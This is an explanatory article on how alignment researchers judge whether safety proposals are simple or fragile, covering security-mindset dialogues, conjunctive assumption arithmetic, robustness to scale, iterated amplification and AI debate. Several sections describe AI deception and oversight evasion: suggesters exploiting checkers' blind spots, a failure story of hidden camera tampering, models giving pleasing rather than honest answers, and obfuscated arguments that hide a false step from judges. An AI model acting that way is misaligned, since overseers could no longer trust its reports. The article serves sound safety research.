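# How Alignment Researchers Judge Whether a Safety Proposal Is Simple or Fragile

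## What researchers mean by a simple or a fragile proposal

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. A safety proposal in this field is a method for building, training or overseeing an AI system so that it does not cause serious harm. Many proposals concern systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers have to judge them before anyone can run a decisive experiment.

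Critics often object that a proposal is too complicated or that it is fragile, meaning that it is likely to stop working after a small or probable change in conditions. Worries about fragility are often about generalization, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs or in situations unlike those in its training. Even a training recipe simple enough to state in two sentences can be fragile if its success depends entirely on how the model generalizes.

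Every proposal has a safety argument, stated or not, that leads from assumptions to the conclusion that a system built by the proposal is safe. A necessary assumption is a claim that must be true for the argument to hold. An argument is conjunctive if it holds only when all of several conditions hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Safety engineers call an argument a safety case when it is written out in full, with its claims, evidence and assumptions, for one system in one setting. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk" as an example of what a safety case for AI might try to establish.

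### Parts, assumptions and missing details

A proposal can be called "complex" because its mechanism has many parts, because its safety argument requires many assumptions, or because its description leaves much unspecified. People who argue about proposals switch between these senses, usually without saying so.

A short online exchange about a plan called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) shows how people can move from calling a proposal complex to calling it fragile. Orthogonal, the alignment research organisation behind QACI, wants to define mathematically a goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then to build an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. The formula for the goal centres on the answers that a human researcher would have given, after an interval of thought, to questions that nobody asked. One commenter complained that clever schemes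 have "too many moving parts" and make too many assumptions, each of which an intelligent adversary could exploit. The reply was that a plan without many moving parts would be lovely but probably isn't possible, and that QACI is not especially complex compared with other plans.

The complaint did not distinguish QACI's parts from its assumptions, and the reply addressed only the parts. Neither person named an assumption that was likely to be false. Another commenter had already warned about this, granting that almost all clever schemes fail but arguing that a community that stops at that generalization will never work out whether or how a particular scheme fails.

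QACI is only partly specified. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* sets out the mathematics, including what they believed were the most critical details. But *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which describes one version, calls the procedure "highly uncomputable" and expresses the hope that an AI could approximate it with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. How good the approximation would have to be remains an open question. Gaps like this can make a proposal look simpler than it is, because nobody can yet count the assumptions that the missing part will need. Some writers point out the gap themselves. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling what AI systems are motivated to do, offers a "structured decomposition of the problems" and expresses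 doubt that this counts as a plan.

### The password file

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of the field's vocabulary for these complaints comes from it. Its central example is from computer security. A computer keeps a file of passwords so it can check them, and an attacker who reads the file can get into every account.

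Amber, a philanthropist in the dialogue, suggests encrypting the password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk, so that an attacker must steal two things instead of one. Coral, a security professional, objects that the computer still has to decrypt the file whenever someone logs in. The machine therefore has states in which it reconstructs the passwords, and an attacker may be able to force it into one of those states. Coral then asks why Amber stops at one key instead of using seven, each hidden in a different place. Amber finds that silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the thefts are not independent. Someone who has found a way to read both the encrypted file and its key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which would give them the other keys too. Each new piece of code for hiding a key is also another place where the fatal bug might be.

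Her own solution is a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute forwards and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. The computer stores only the hash of each password. At login it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still can't log in with what it contains, so the safety argument no longer depends on nobody being able to read the file.

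Amber then proposes that a true security expert makes the system simpler. Coral says this is almost right, but that the expert simplifies the reasoning about the system. Most of the example's value lies in this correction. A hash function is itself intricate, and the argument for using one still depends on assumptions, since somebody might discover how to reverse the hash and some users will choose "password" as their password. Coral would therefore still protect the file in case the hash is secretly broken, and would "salt" the passwords by mixing extra data into each one before hashing it. She has replaced an assumption about freshly written file-hiding code with one about a standard cryptographic tool that many people have already tried to break.

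Yudkowsky also gives an AI example in which adding a part removes an assumption. He had talked about measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case of a breakthrough overnight with no human watching. The other person thought such rapid gains unlikely. According to MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. If the system pauses itself after a set amount of improvement and waits for a programmer's approval, the argument for its safety does not depend on how fast it improves. This adds a pause and a meter that has to work, but it removes one uncertain claim about the future.

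Still, a proposal with more parts usually rests on more assumptions, which is presumably why people confuse the two in conversation. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral remarks that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the general-purpose system Ubuntu does. OpenBSD's developers could not review that much code as carefully as they do now, or keep that many assumptions in their heads. Every component that an attacker can reach, directly or through other components, needs its own reason to be trusted.

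Abram Demski, in *Security Mindset*, a reference entry last updated in 2022, summarized the two dialogues as three marks of a good security argument. The argument makes as few assumptions as possible, since each one could be wrong. Each assumption is very certain on its own. And the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee. The third mark is easy to neglect. A developer could prove with near certainty that a chatbot will never print one particular forbidden sentence, but that would be almost no evidence that the chatbot is safe.

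These marks can conflict. Yudkowsky acknowledges this through Coral, who says that two true assumptions are better than one false one, "so simplicity isn't everything". She also sees merit in disjunctive arguments, where a fallback can save the system if the main defence fails. But she rejects using many weak defences in place of one strong one. Her example is an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, assuming that they can't all be breakable. An intern at the US National Security Agency breaks the result in an afternoon.

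Critics usually challenge an assumption with a failure story, a concrete, plausible sequence of events in which people carry out the proposal as described and things still end badly. They rarely just say that the assumption is unlikely to hold. The story illustrates a failure mode, a condition under which there is a real chance that the method does not provide safety. For example, one failure mode of Amber's hidden keys is that an attacker reads the disk directly, and adding more keys does not prevent this.

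### What the number of assumptions implies

Demski's remark that each assumption is another chance to be wrong can be stated mathematically. Suppose a safety argument needs n independent assumptions, meaning that learning one is false does not change the probability that another is. If each is true with probability p, the probability that all of them are true is pⁿ. With five assumptions that each have a 0.9 probability of being true, this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

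Assumptions about one AI system are seldom independent, though, and without independence the probabilities alone give only a range:

max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ P(all n assumptions hold) ≤ p

The upper limit holds because the assumptions can't be more likely to all be true than any one of them is. The probability reaches this limit when the assumptions all hold together or all fail together. The lower limit holds because each assumption fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one fails is at most n(1 − p). It equals n(1 − p) when no two assumptions ever fail together. With five assumptions at 0.9, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%.

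| Assumptions | Probability of each | Worst case | If independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A proposal that rests on a single assumption at 0.5 is thus no better than the worst case for five assumptions at 0.9, so making fewer assumptions is not enough reason to prefer it. Ten assumptions at 0.99 are better still, but with ten at 0.9, the chance that all of them hold could be zero.

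The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is the tightest possible bound when the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

Premises that the argument does not strictly need count for less. In the encyclopedia's example, the conclusion is "p, and also q or r", and the premises are p, q, r and an irrelevant claim s, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding these gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, which is nearly useless. Dropping s lowers the limit to 5/11. Since either q or r would be enough on its own, each gets half weight, which lowers the limit to 3/11. Someone who counts the sentences in a safety argument without checking which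 ones it needs can therefore be off by a factor of three.

Dependence also affects the two kinds of argument in opposite ways. If five necessary assumptions tend to fail together, the chance that all of them hold rises towards 0.9. But fallback defences that tend to fail together, as with the seven keys, give less protection, which is a risk for any plan that stacks up safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues tried the arithmetic on a small, hypothetical piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. It supported the claim that within seven days a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline. They assigned made-up probabilities to three claims that rested on evidence and four side-claims that linked the steps, including a 0.6 chance that monitoring would catch every new attack within a day. Multiplication gave an overall confidence of 0.2, and the worst-case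 formula gave zero. For an overall confidence of 95%, each of the seven components needed a probability of about 99.3% under either formula, and a whole safety case would have many more components.

They pointed out that adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the score, so a more thorough safety case looks worse than a sloppy one. The three claims about the company's response were also not really independent, since all of them might depend on the same staff and budget.

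Deleting lines is the wrong way to improve the score. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the method that Barrett and colleagues used, warns against removing subclaims in this way because the case then becomes inductive, meaning that the remaining claims at best make the conclusion likely and no longer guarantee it. The case still depends on the dropped assumption, but nobody is examining it. Coral's hash was different because it changed the system so that the assumption was no longer needed. A short list of assumptions may mean that the designers did what Coral did or only that they wrote less down, and the count alone doesn't show which. The individual probabilities may also be inaccurate.

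### Robustness to scale

In those formulas, an assumption is either true or false. But an assumption can be true of this year's AI system and false of its successor, which makes a proposal that depends on it fragile in a more specific way. The field's terms for this come from Garrabrant (2018), *Robustness to Scale*. A proposal is robust to scale if it still works, or fails without disaster, when the system or one of its parts becomes more or less capable.

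A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the AI being too weak to do something. Suppose developers give an AI an incentive to do one thing and restrict it so that the best way to do that thing has a side effect they like. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. Garrabrant suggests imagining that the AI really did maximize whatever it is optimizing for, and checking whether the result is acceptable.

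Robustness to scaling down means that safety does not depend on the AI being strong enough. His example is a system that predicts what humans would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It behaves well if the predictions are perfect, but if they are mediocre, the errors can multiply as the system stacks many predicted humans together, and it may end up pursuing a nearly random goal. He asks only that a weakened system fail gracefully, not that it keep working.

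Robustness to relative scale concerns systems whose parts need to be similarly capable. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, a suggester that becomes more capable than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. This is an ongoing problem for scalable oversight, the methods that let people or weaker AI systems judge the work of more capable systems.

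Readers accepted the terms more readily than the requirement that proposals be robust to scale. One commenter under *Robustness to Scale* cared less about scaling down, since developers can test whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The same commenter was ambivalent about relative scale and thought a scheme might need only a very weak assumption, such as that one more small training update doesn't make a model much better. Someone objected that this assumption fails when the two sides play different roles, because training may improve one faster than the other, and the commenter agreed that those are the interesting cases. Another reader, adamShimi, doubted that relative scale belongs with scaling up and scaling down, because he saw no reason to expect a large gap between two parts produced by the same training approach.

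Scaling down, on the other hand, has gained an advocate. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the alignment company Conjecture, is by a researcher who had long failed to see the point of the idea but then found it useful against a certain kind of claim. Some people had argued that alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because complete insight into a model's thinking would reveal every problem in advance. This argument seemed to have only one assumption, but it fails if the insight is very good rather than complete.

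Some readers also objected to the standard as a whole. One with experience of complex systems pointed out that properties that look independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude, so even a proposal that passes the test deserves some suspicion. Another feared that people with flawed but promising ideas would read the post and abandon those ideas. Garrabrant had not demanded that much. He worries a great deal about proposals that aren't robust to scale, because he expects capabilities to rise quickly, but he accepts that researchers may have to rely on such systems anyway and take care not to push them too far.

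### Does training count as an adversary?

The discussion so far draws on computer security, where someone is actively looking for the weak assumption. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison is misleading. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he describes machine learning as a distinct field, with practices that would be bizarre in security. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. They can also double a model's size without changing anything else, and it will generally still train.

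A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because the attackers adapt. Pope's main point is that a training process won't change its own tendencies to defeat a training technique, so he considers a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution. He adds that no human can withstand every possible input either. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. To him, the important question is whether a person or an AI avoids the situations that would corrupt them. Pope concedes that users attack deployed models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he denies that this future possibility makes today's training adversarial.

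Critics still complain about borrowed intuitions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer parables and analogies instead of evidence in their book on AI risk.

Yudkowsky had an answer to Pope's main point six years before Pope made it. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that the optimization matters more than the adversary. She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. A process that selects for the effects of misbehaviour can find one quickly, even without malice. Training is a selection process of that general sort. It adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the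 scoring is flawed. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) give a concrete example in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* When developers train a student model to satisfy a teacher model, they are optimizing the student against the teacher, so weaknesses in the teacher can lead to misalignment without an outside attacker.

This reply seems right that training can find weak points, but it leaves open how often training finds ones that matter. Pope would answer that large pretrained models already have sensible expectations about what people mean, so they exploit loose specifications less than older systems did. The same disagreement appears in the discussion of the post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, which argues that making an AI more powerful strengthens its adversarial parts along with its useful ones. A commenter replied that developers can try to avoid powerful adversarial optimization in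 the first place, and that if they succeed, they won't need security.

The two camps agree on that aim. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes the task as configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it does not become adversarial, and Pope wants the same. They disagree about how narrow the target is. A critic who debated Pope granted that training is a neutral search for a program that scores well on the chosen data, but said that most choices of scoring rule and data would still miss the target. If so, developers would need the security mindset early, when they decide what to train for.

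Pope's 99% means that 99 training runs out of 100 yield an AI with good values, and if so, the comparison with security looks weak. The comparison seems stronger for a technique that yields an AI that behaves well in 99% of situations, because anything that searches for the remaining 1%, whether a user, a training process or the AI's own planning, may find it.

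## Iterated amplification: several parts that must all work

Iterated amplification is an attempt to make AI systems more capable without the kind of search that finds such weak points. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it for tasks too large for one person to do or even judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model can learn to imitate people's judgments of the designs, but those may be far from the best possible. Waiting to see which design works better would delay each new piece of training data by about ten years.

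### The cycle of splitting and imitation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a version for answering questions. It repeats five steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones. For the transit designs, these might be which one costs less, which one serves people better, and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of a weak AI assistant answer the smaller questions.
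3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new model to predict what the whole group, meaning the person plus the copies, would answer.
5. The new model replaces the old assistant, and the cycle starts again.

Researchers call the first three steps amplification and the fourth distillation. At the start, the assistant answers at random, so the new model learns to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. In the next round, the assistant is slightly useful, so the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the next model learns to answer those alone.

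If each person asks k smaller questions and every round of training copies the group perfectly, then after n rounds the model stands in for 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people. With five questions each and ten rounds, that is about 2.4 million people. Nobody has to assemble a group that large, because each round adds only one layer of smaller questions. The trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the group it imitates.

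The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of the assistant to do better than one copy would. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the new model still has something to learn from. The researchers supported this assumption by pointing out that human organizations often do much better than individuals.

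The safety argument works by induction. The first assistant is too weak to be dangerous, and each round must produce a stronger assistant that is still safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which rates alignment methods against seven failure modes, explains that the approach is appealing because everything the stronger AI can do originates in human supervision. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) says the version based on imitation is probably the most straightforward form of amplification, but still has "a number of moving parts". In that paper's full proposal, the group also inspects the model during training.

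### Yudkowsky's charges and Christiano's replies

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to Christiano's plan, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan.

Overall, Yudkowsky objected that the plan had many free variables and that he could see no single setting of them that made the whole plan work. Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make another worse. For example, Yudkowsky believed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but the plan he had heard limited each simulated worker to one day because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month. He also recalled a scheme for catching dishonest imitators, in which developers would train a million different models to predict a person's behaviour and test them against the real person wherever the models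 disagreed. That would make the system a million times more expensive, and he estimated that exposing each bad predictor could take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thinking.

Here researchers judge whether the assumptions are consistent with each other. Each can be plausible on its own, but if they contradict one another, there is no chance that they all hold, so an argument that needs all of them fails.

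Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties but disputed Yudkowsky's account of his current beliefs. The million predictors had been one of three options, and he had since become pessimistic about it and more hopeful about verifying models and understanding their internals. He thought a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would probably be enough, under plausible assumptions. He said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the plan. He also argued that the alternatives were no better, because MIRI's theoretical research would run into most of the same core problems, and working on it first looked to him like procrastination.

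A commenter on another of Christiano's posts, which offered prizes for criticism, described a similar conflict over how finely to split tasks. The pieces must be small to be safe, but people then lose skills they can't put into words, such as a translator's feel for a language. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training techniques, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He considered copying human expertise a different problem and doubted that it always had a clean solution.

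Yudkowsky's second objection was that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, though the man understands none of it. Similarly, good people who each handle a small piece of a computation could carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands. Yudkowsky imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus. If they managed it by blindly following steps, their good intentions would not influence how anyone used the result.

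This charge offers a counterexample to a single necessary assumption. Christiano replied that he had never relied on that assumption. He thought specific optimization pressures cause misalignment, and he wanted to start with weak agents that weren't misaligned, combine them in a way that added capability without introducing misalignment, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning agents can still carry out harmful optimization together, which would put the plan "back to square one". But he thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and he suggested that he and his critic find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiment.

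This reply replaces a false premise with a narrower one, that a group can become more capable without harmful optimization. The narrower premise is hard to check because Christiano himself said he still needed to better understand the forms of optimization that cause trouble.

The third charge concerned imitation. Yudkowsky saw real promise in it, since an exact copy of a good person's behaviour would have that person's good qualities and nothing hidden. Ordinary training doesn't rule out hidden behaviour, because developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but have much more trouble checking that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

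Exact imitation is hard, though. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. To imitate a person perfectly, an AI would need all of that person's abilities on top of its own, and Yudkowsky expected such an AI to be a dangerous superintelligence before the safety scheme had started. A less exact copy would take less effort to build, but its safety would depend on the kind of errors it made. A slightly less intelligent copy of Christiano would probably still be safe, but a copy that was only good enough to fool human judges could have any flaw that humans can't detect. The proposal would then be fragile, because a modest loss of accuracy might remove the whole safety guarantee.

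Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation. He wanted imperfect copies to be incompetent without being dangerous, which required two more things. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer with insight into a model's thinking can recognize when the model has chosen an action for its harmful effects. The second was reliability, meaning that developers can find the situations in which a model would behave very badly, or show that there are none. He called both hard problems, "in addition to the assumption that amplification will work". If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

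By Christiano's own account, then, the safety argument works only if at least three assumptions are all true. Neither man gave probabilities for them. If each had a 0.7 chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be 0.34 if they were independent, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 if they were not. They are not independent, because Christiano expected amplification to produce the smarter overseer. If amplification failed, informed oversight would probably fail too.

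Later in 2018, in a comment thread, Yudkowsky objected to the recursive design. He did not expect "weird complicated ideas about recursion" to work on the first try, or even the tenth, within the six months of extra work that he thought the plan allowed. He compared them to generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks that train against each other and are notoriously unstable. This objection depends on how many parts are untried and how many attempts developers will get. He also doubted that recursion contributed anything important, arguing that engineers who want an airplane don't learn to build birds and then join lots of them together.

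Christiano answered that GANs did more or less work the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, has said he had them running the night he thought of them. More importantly, Christiano argued, amplification would not have to work on the first try, because researchers could test it many times on weaker systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. He compared the goal to a cryptographic library. Programmers work hard to get one running, and harder the first few times they scale it up. After that, as computers get faster, they can run the same algorithms with larger security settings, and messages stay secret without much further work.

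The comparison depends on weak systems showing the failures that matter. Yudkowsky expected trained models to contain odd flaws that only a powerful search would find, so tests on weak systems could miss them.

Christiano also put numbers on the disagreement. As he understood it, he was arguing for more than a one-third chance that AI alignment is the kind of task that scales well, while Yudkowsky was arguing for more than a 90% chance that it isn't. Both figures are Christiano's, and they concern alignment in general, not the chance that iterated amplification will work. He also thought it quite possible that alignment would need a lot of continuing, improvised effort.

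Although Yudkowsky didn't think the plan worked in its current state, he ended his original critique by saying that he was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### Experiments on splitting up questions

Christiano and colleagues tested the full cycle on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions for each puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. A hand-written program did all the splitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real questions. There was also a small loss at each level of difficulty, because a group can answer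 a harder question correctly only if several easier answers are correct.

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied the human side of amplification under the name factored cognition. In *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans reported an experiment from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen them. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours.

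In the longest chain, one faulty line of code went unfixed through 41 people, who each had ten minutes and had trouble finding it. One participant recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Goldhaber and Evans were cautious about the result because the players were inexperienced, most problems received little work, and the players weren't rigorously compared with people working alone. The players also worked in a chain, while amplification needs a tree of separate subquestions.

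Ought (2020) came closer to that. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges then rated individual steps of the argument without seeing the rest. A claim passed only if every step passed, so this test was conjunctive too.

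The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, which averaged about four steps, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and only one of the 25 false ones did, which is 69% accuracy. But the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and under two other settings accuracy was 59% and 55%. They called the method brittle in its current form because judges disagreed so much about the same steps. They also couldn't show that two layers of argument worked better than one.

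One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was commenting on their immaturity. Other parts of the review showed that they were older, though no short quotation made this clear. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry, since each judge could do their job properly and still miss what any reader of the whole review would notice.

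Failures like these are weak evidence against factored cognition. One commenter pointed out that Ought chose tasks on which success would support a safety argument, so failing at them with a few people did not show that the idea was hopeless.

Two studies from 2026 used much stronger models and partly reversed the roles, so that the model split the question and people answered the parts it was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried this on questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, although some of these figures rest on only about a dozen questions. Splitting did not help on three tests of detecting deception. The model had divided up the surface content of a conversation, such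 as gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions and allowed repeated splitting. With assistance, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Google's Gemini got wrong by itself, where human judgment was most needed, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. One possible reason is that the model had already filled in most of the answers, including 96% on one dataset, which left people mainly to review its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the changes.

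### Knowledge that no subquestion brings out

In the 2018 comment thread, Yudkowsky also argued that much of intelligence lies below the level of words. In his view, someone who can reason aloud about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it is missing something essential. In 2020, Christiano published his own failure story, which depends on a similar gap.

Christiano began with a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say. To do this well, the model may need to represent her thoughts in detail. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a report of her thoughts. Christiano called such knowledge inaccessible if training the model on things people can check doesn't also lead it to report that knowledge correctly.

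In his later summary of the story, an AI watches a huge number of videos and searches through many possible models of the physical world for one that predicts them. The model it finds also covers events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. This is commercially valuable and hard to replace. But the search is far too large and complicated to divide into subquestions, so an amplified group never learns the information the model contains.

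If developers refuse to use the model, competitors who do use it will overtake them. If developers use it to choose plans, they may pick one in which computers out of view tamper with the cameras. The pictures would look wonderful to the people judging the plan, and amplification would give them no way to find out what was really happening.

Asking the model directly may not help, because when people can't check the answers, training can't easily reward honest answers over whatever the trainers would find most convincing. Giving the convincing answer may even be easier to learn, since the model only has to replace each question with "what answer would please the person training me?"

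Christiano concluded that amplification was unlikely to be a complete solution. He still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, and he knew of no rival approach that had made progress on this problem. One reader was more pessimistic and expected any method of unlocking the hidden knowledge to reduce performance or create a new weakness. Another was more hopeful that human reasoning, extended over a long time, would carry over to such questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later addressed the problem. By then, Christiano was rejecting any method for which he could tell one plausible failure story.

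The plan could fail even if every part worked as described, no matter how many parts it had. This is because it needs the group to keep up with everything that ordinary training can discover, as well as the key assumption of 2018, that a group can do better than one of its members.

### Where the method stands in 2026

The published experiments have not refuted iterated amplification. Only the experiments on toy puzzles ran the whole cycle, while the studies with people tested single pieces of it. The experiments also don't show that the method is too slow or too expensive to use. The toy runs doubled the computation, which is well within the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered nearly fatal. But nobody had to be paid to split questions in those runs, and the relay suggests that this could be expensive.

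Other methods seem to have absorbed the central idea of iterated amplification. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists it as a proposal for scalable oversight, alongside debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AIs. The paper also describes a more general approach, in which people check easy subtasks and their judgments feed into a verdict on the main task. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the 2018 paper as an inspiration for its method, in which an AI breaks a complex request into a tree of small choices and the user's preferences accumulate as they work through it.

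Some researchers are instead looking for methods that don't require splitting tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that are hard to divide. It relies on specialists who can each rule out certain answers, even if none can verify the whole answer. Neither this method nor the tree of choices needs a long series of models that each pass their safety on to the next, so the success of either would not answer Yudkowsky's doubts about recursion.

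## Debate: a false assumption and the repair that added new ones

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either system. The idea came from their attempt to better understand iterated amplification, in which a person splits up the hard questions. In debate, an opponent instead chooses which part of an argument to examine more closely.

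Both systems see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks the debater who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The judge only needs to check a small part of the argument. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The debater must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false. The opponent picks a false count, and the debater divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

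The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues called their central claim. They considered this an empirical question. They hoped that, if it was true, honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters, ordinary training would lead them to this strategy and keep them there, and the debaters would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

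They also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time.

The experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image, and with random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then one debater argued for the true digit and another for a false one, taking turns to choose which pixels to reveal. The true digit won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% without this rule. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and before each move they played out 10,000 simulated games against the actual judge. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about debates in which neither side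 can find the flaw.

### How a liar can hide one false step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers added rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, a new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate.

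The researchers had no rule against a trick they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

The recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its result is false. So if A is false, the liar's only false assertion is "A is true", and if A is true, the only false one is "if A, then F". An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion is false.

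The liar can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time. This gives four assertions, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and an opponent who picks one to examine has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a more familiar example. A fast test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. In the physics debates, the flawed arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

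Honest arguments can also be long and conjunctive. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two for comparison, and they had around 30 steps with less than half of each argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, and the researchers thought this was probably too much to ask. A judge who checks a few steps will find them all correct if the argument is honest, and almost always if it is obfuscated. As far as the researchers could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

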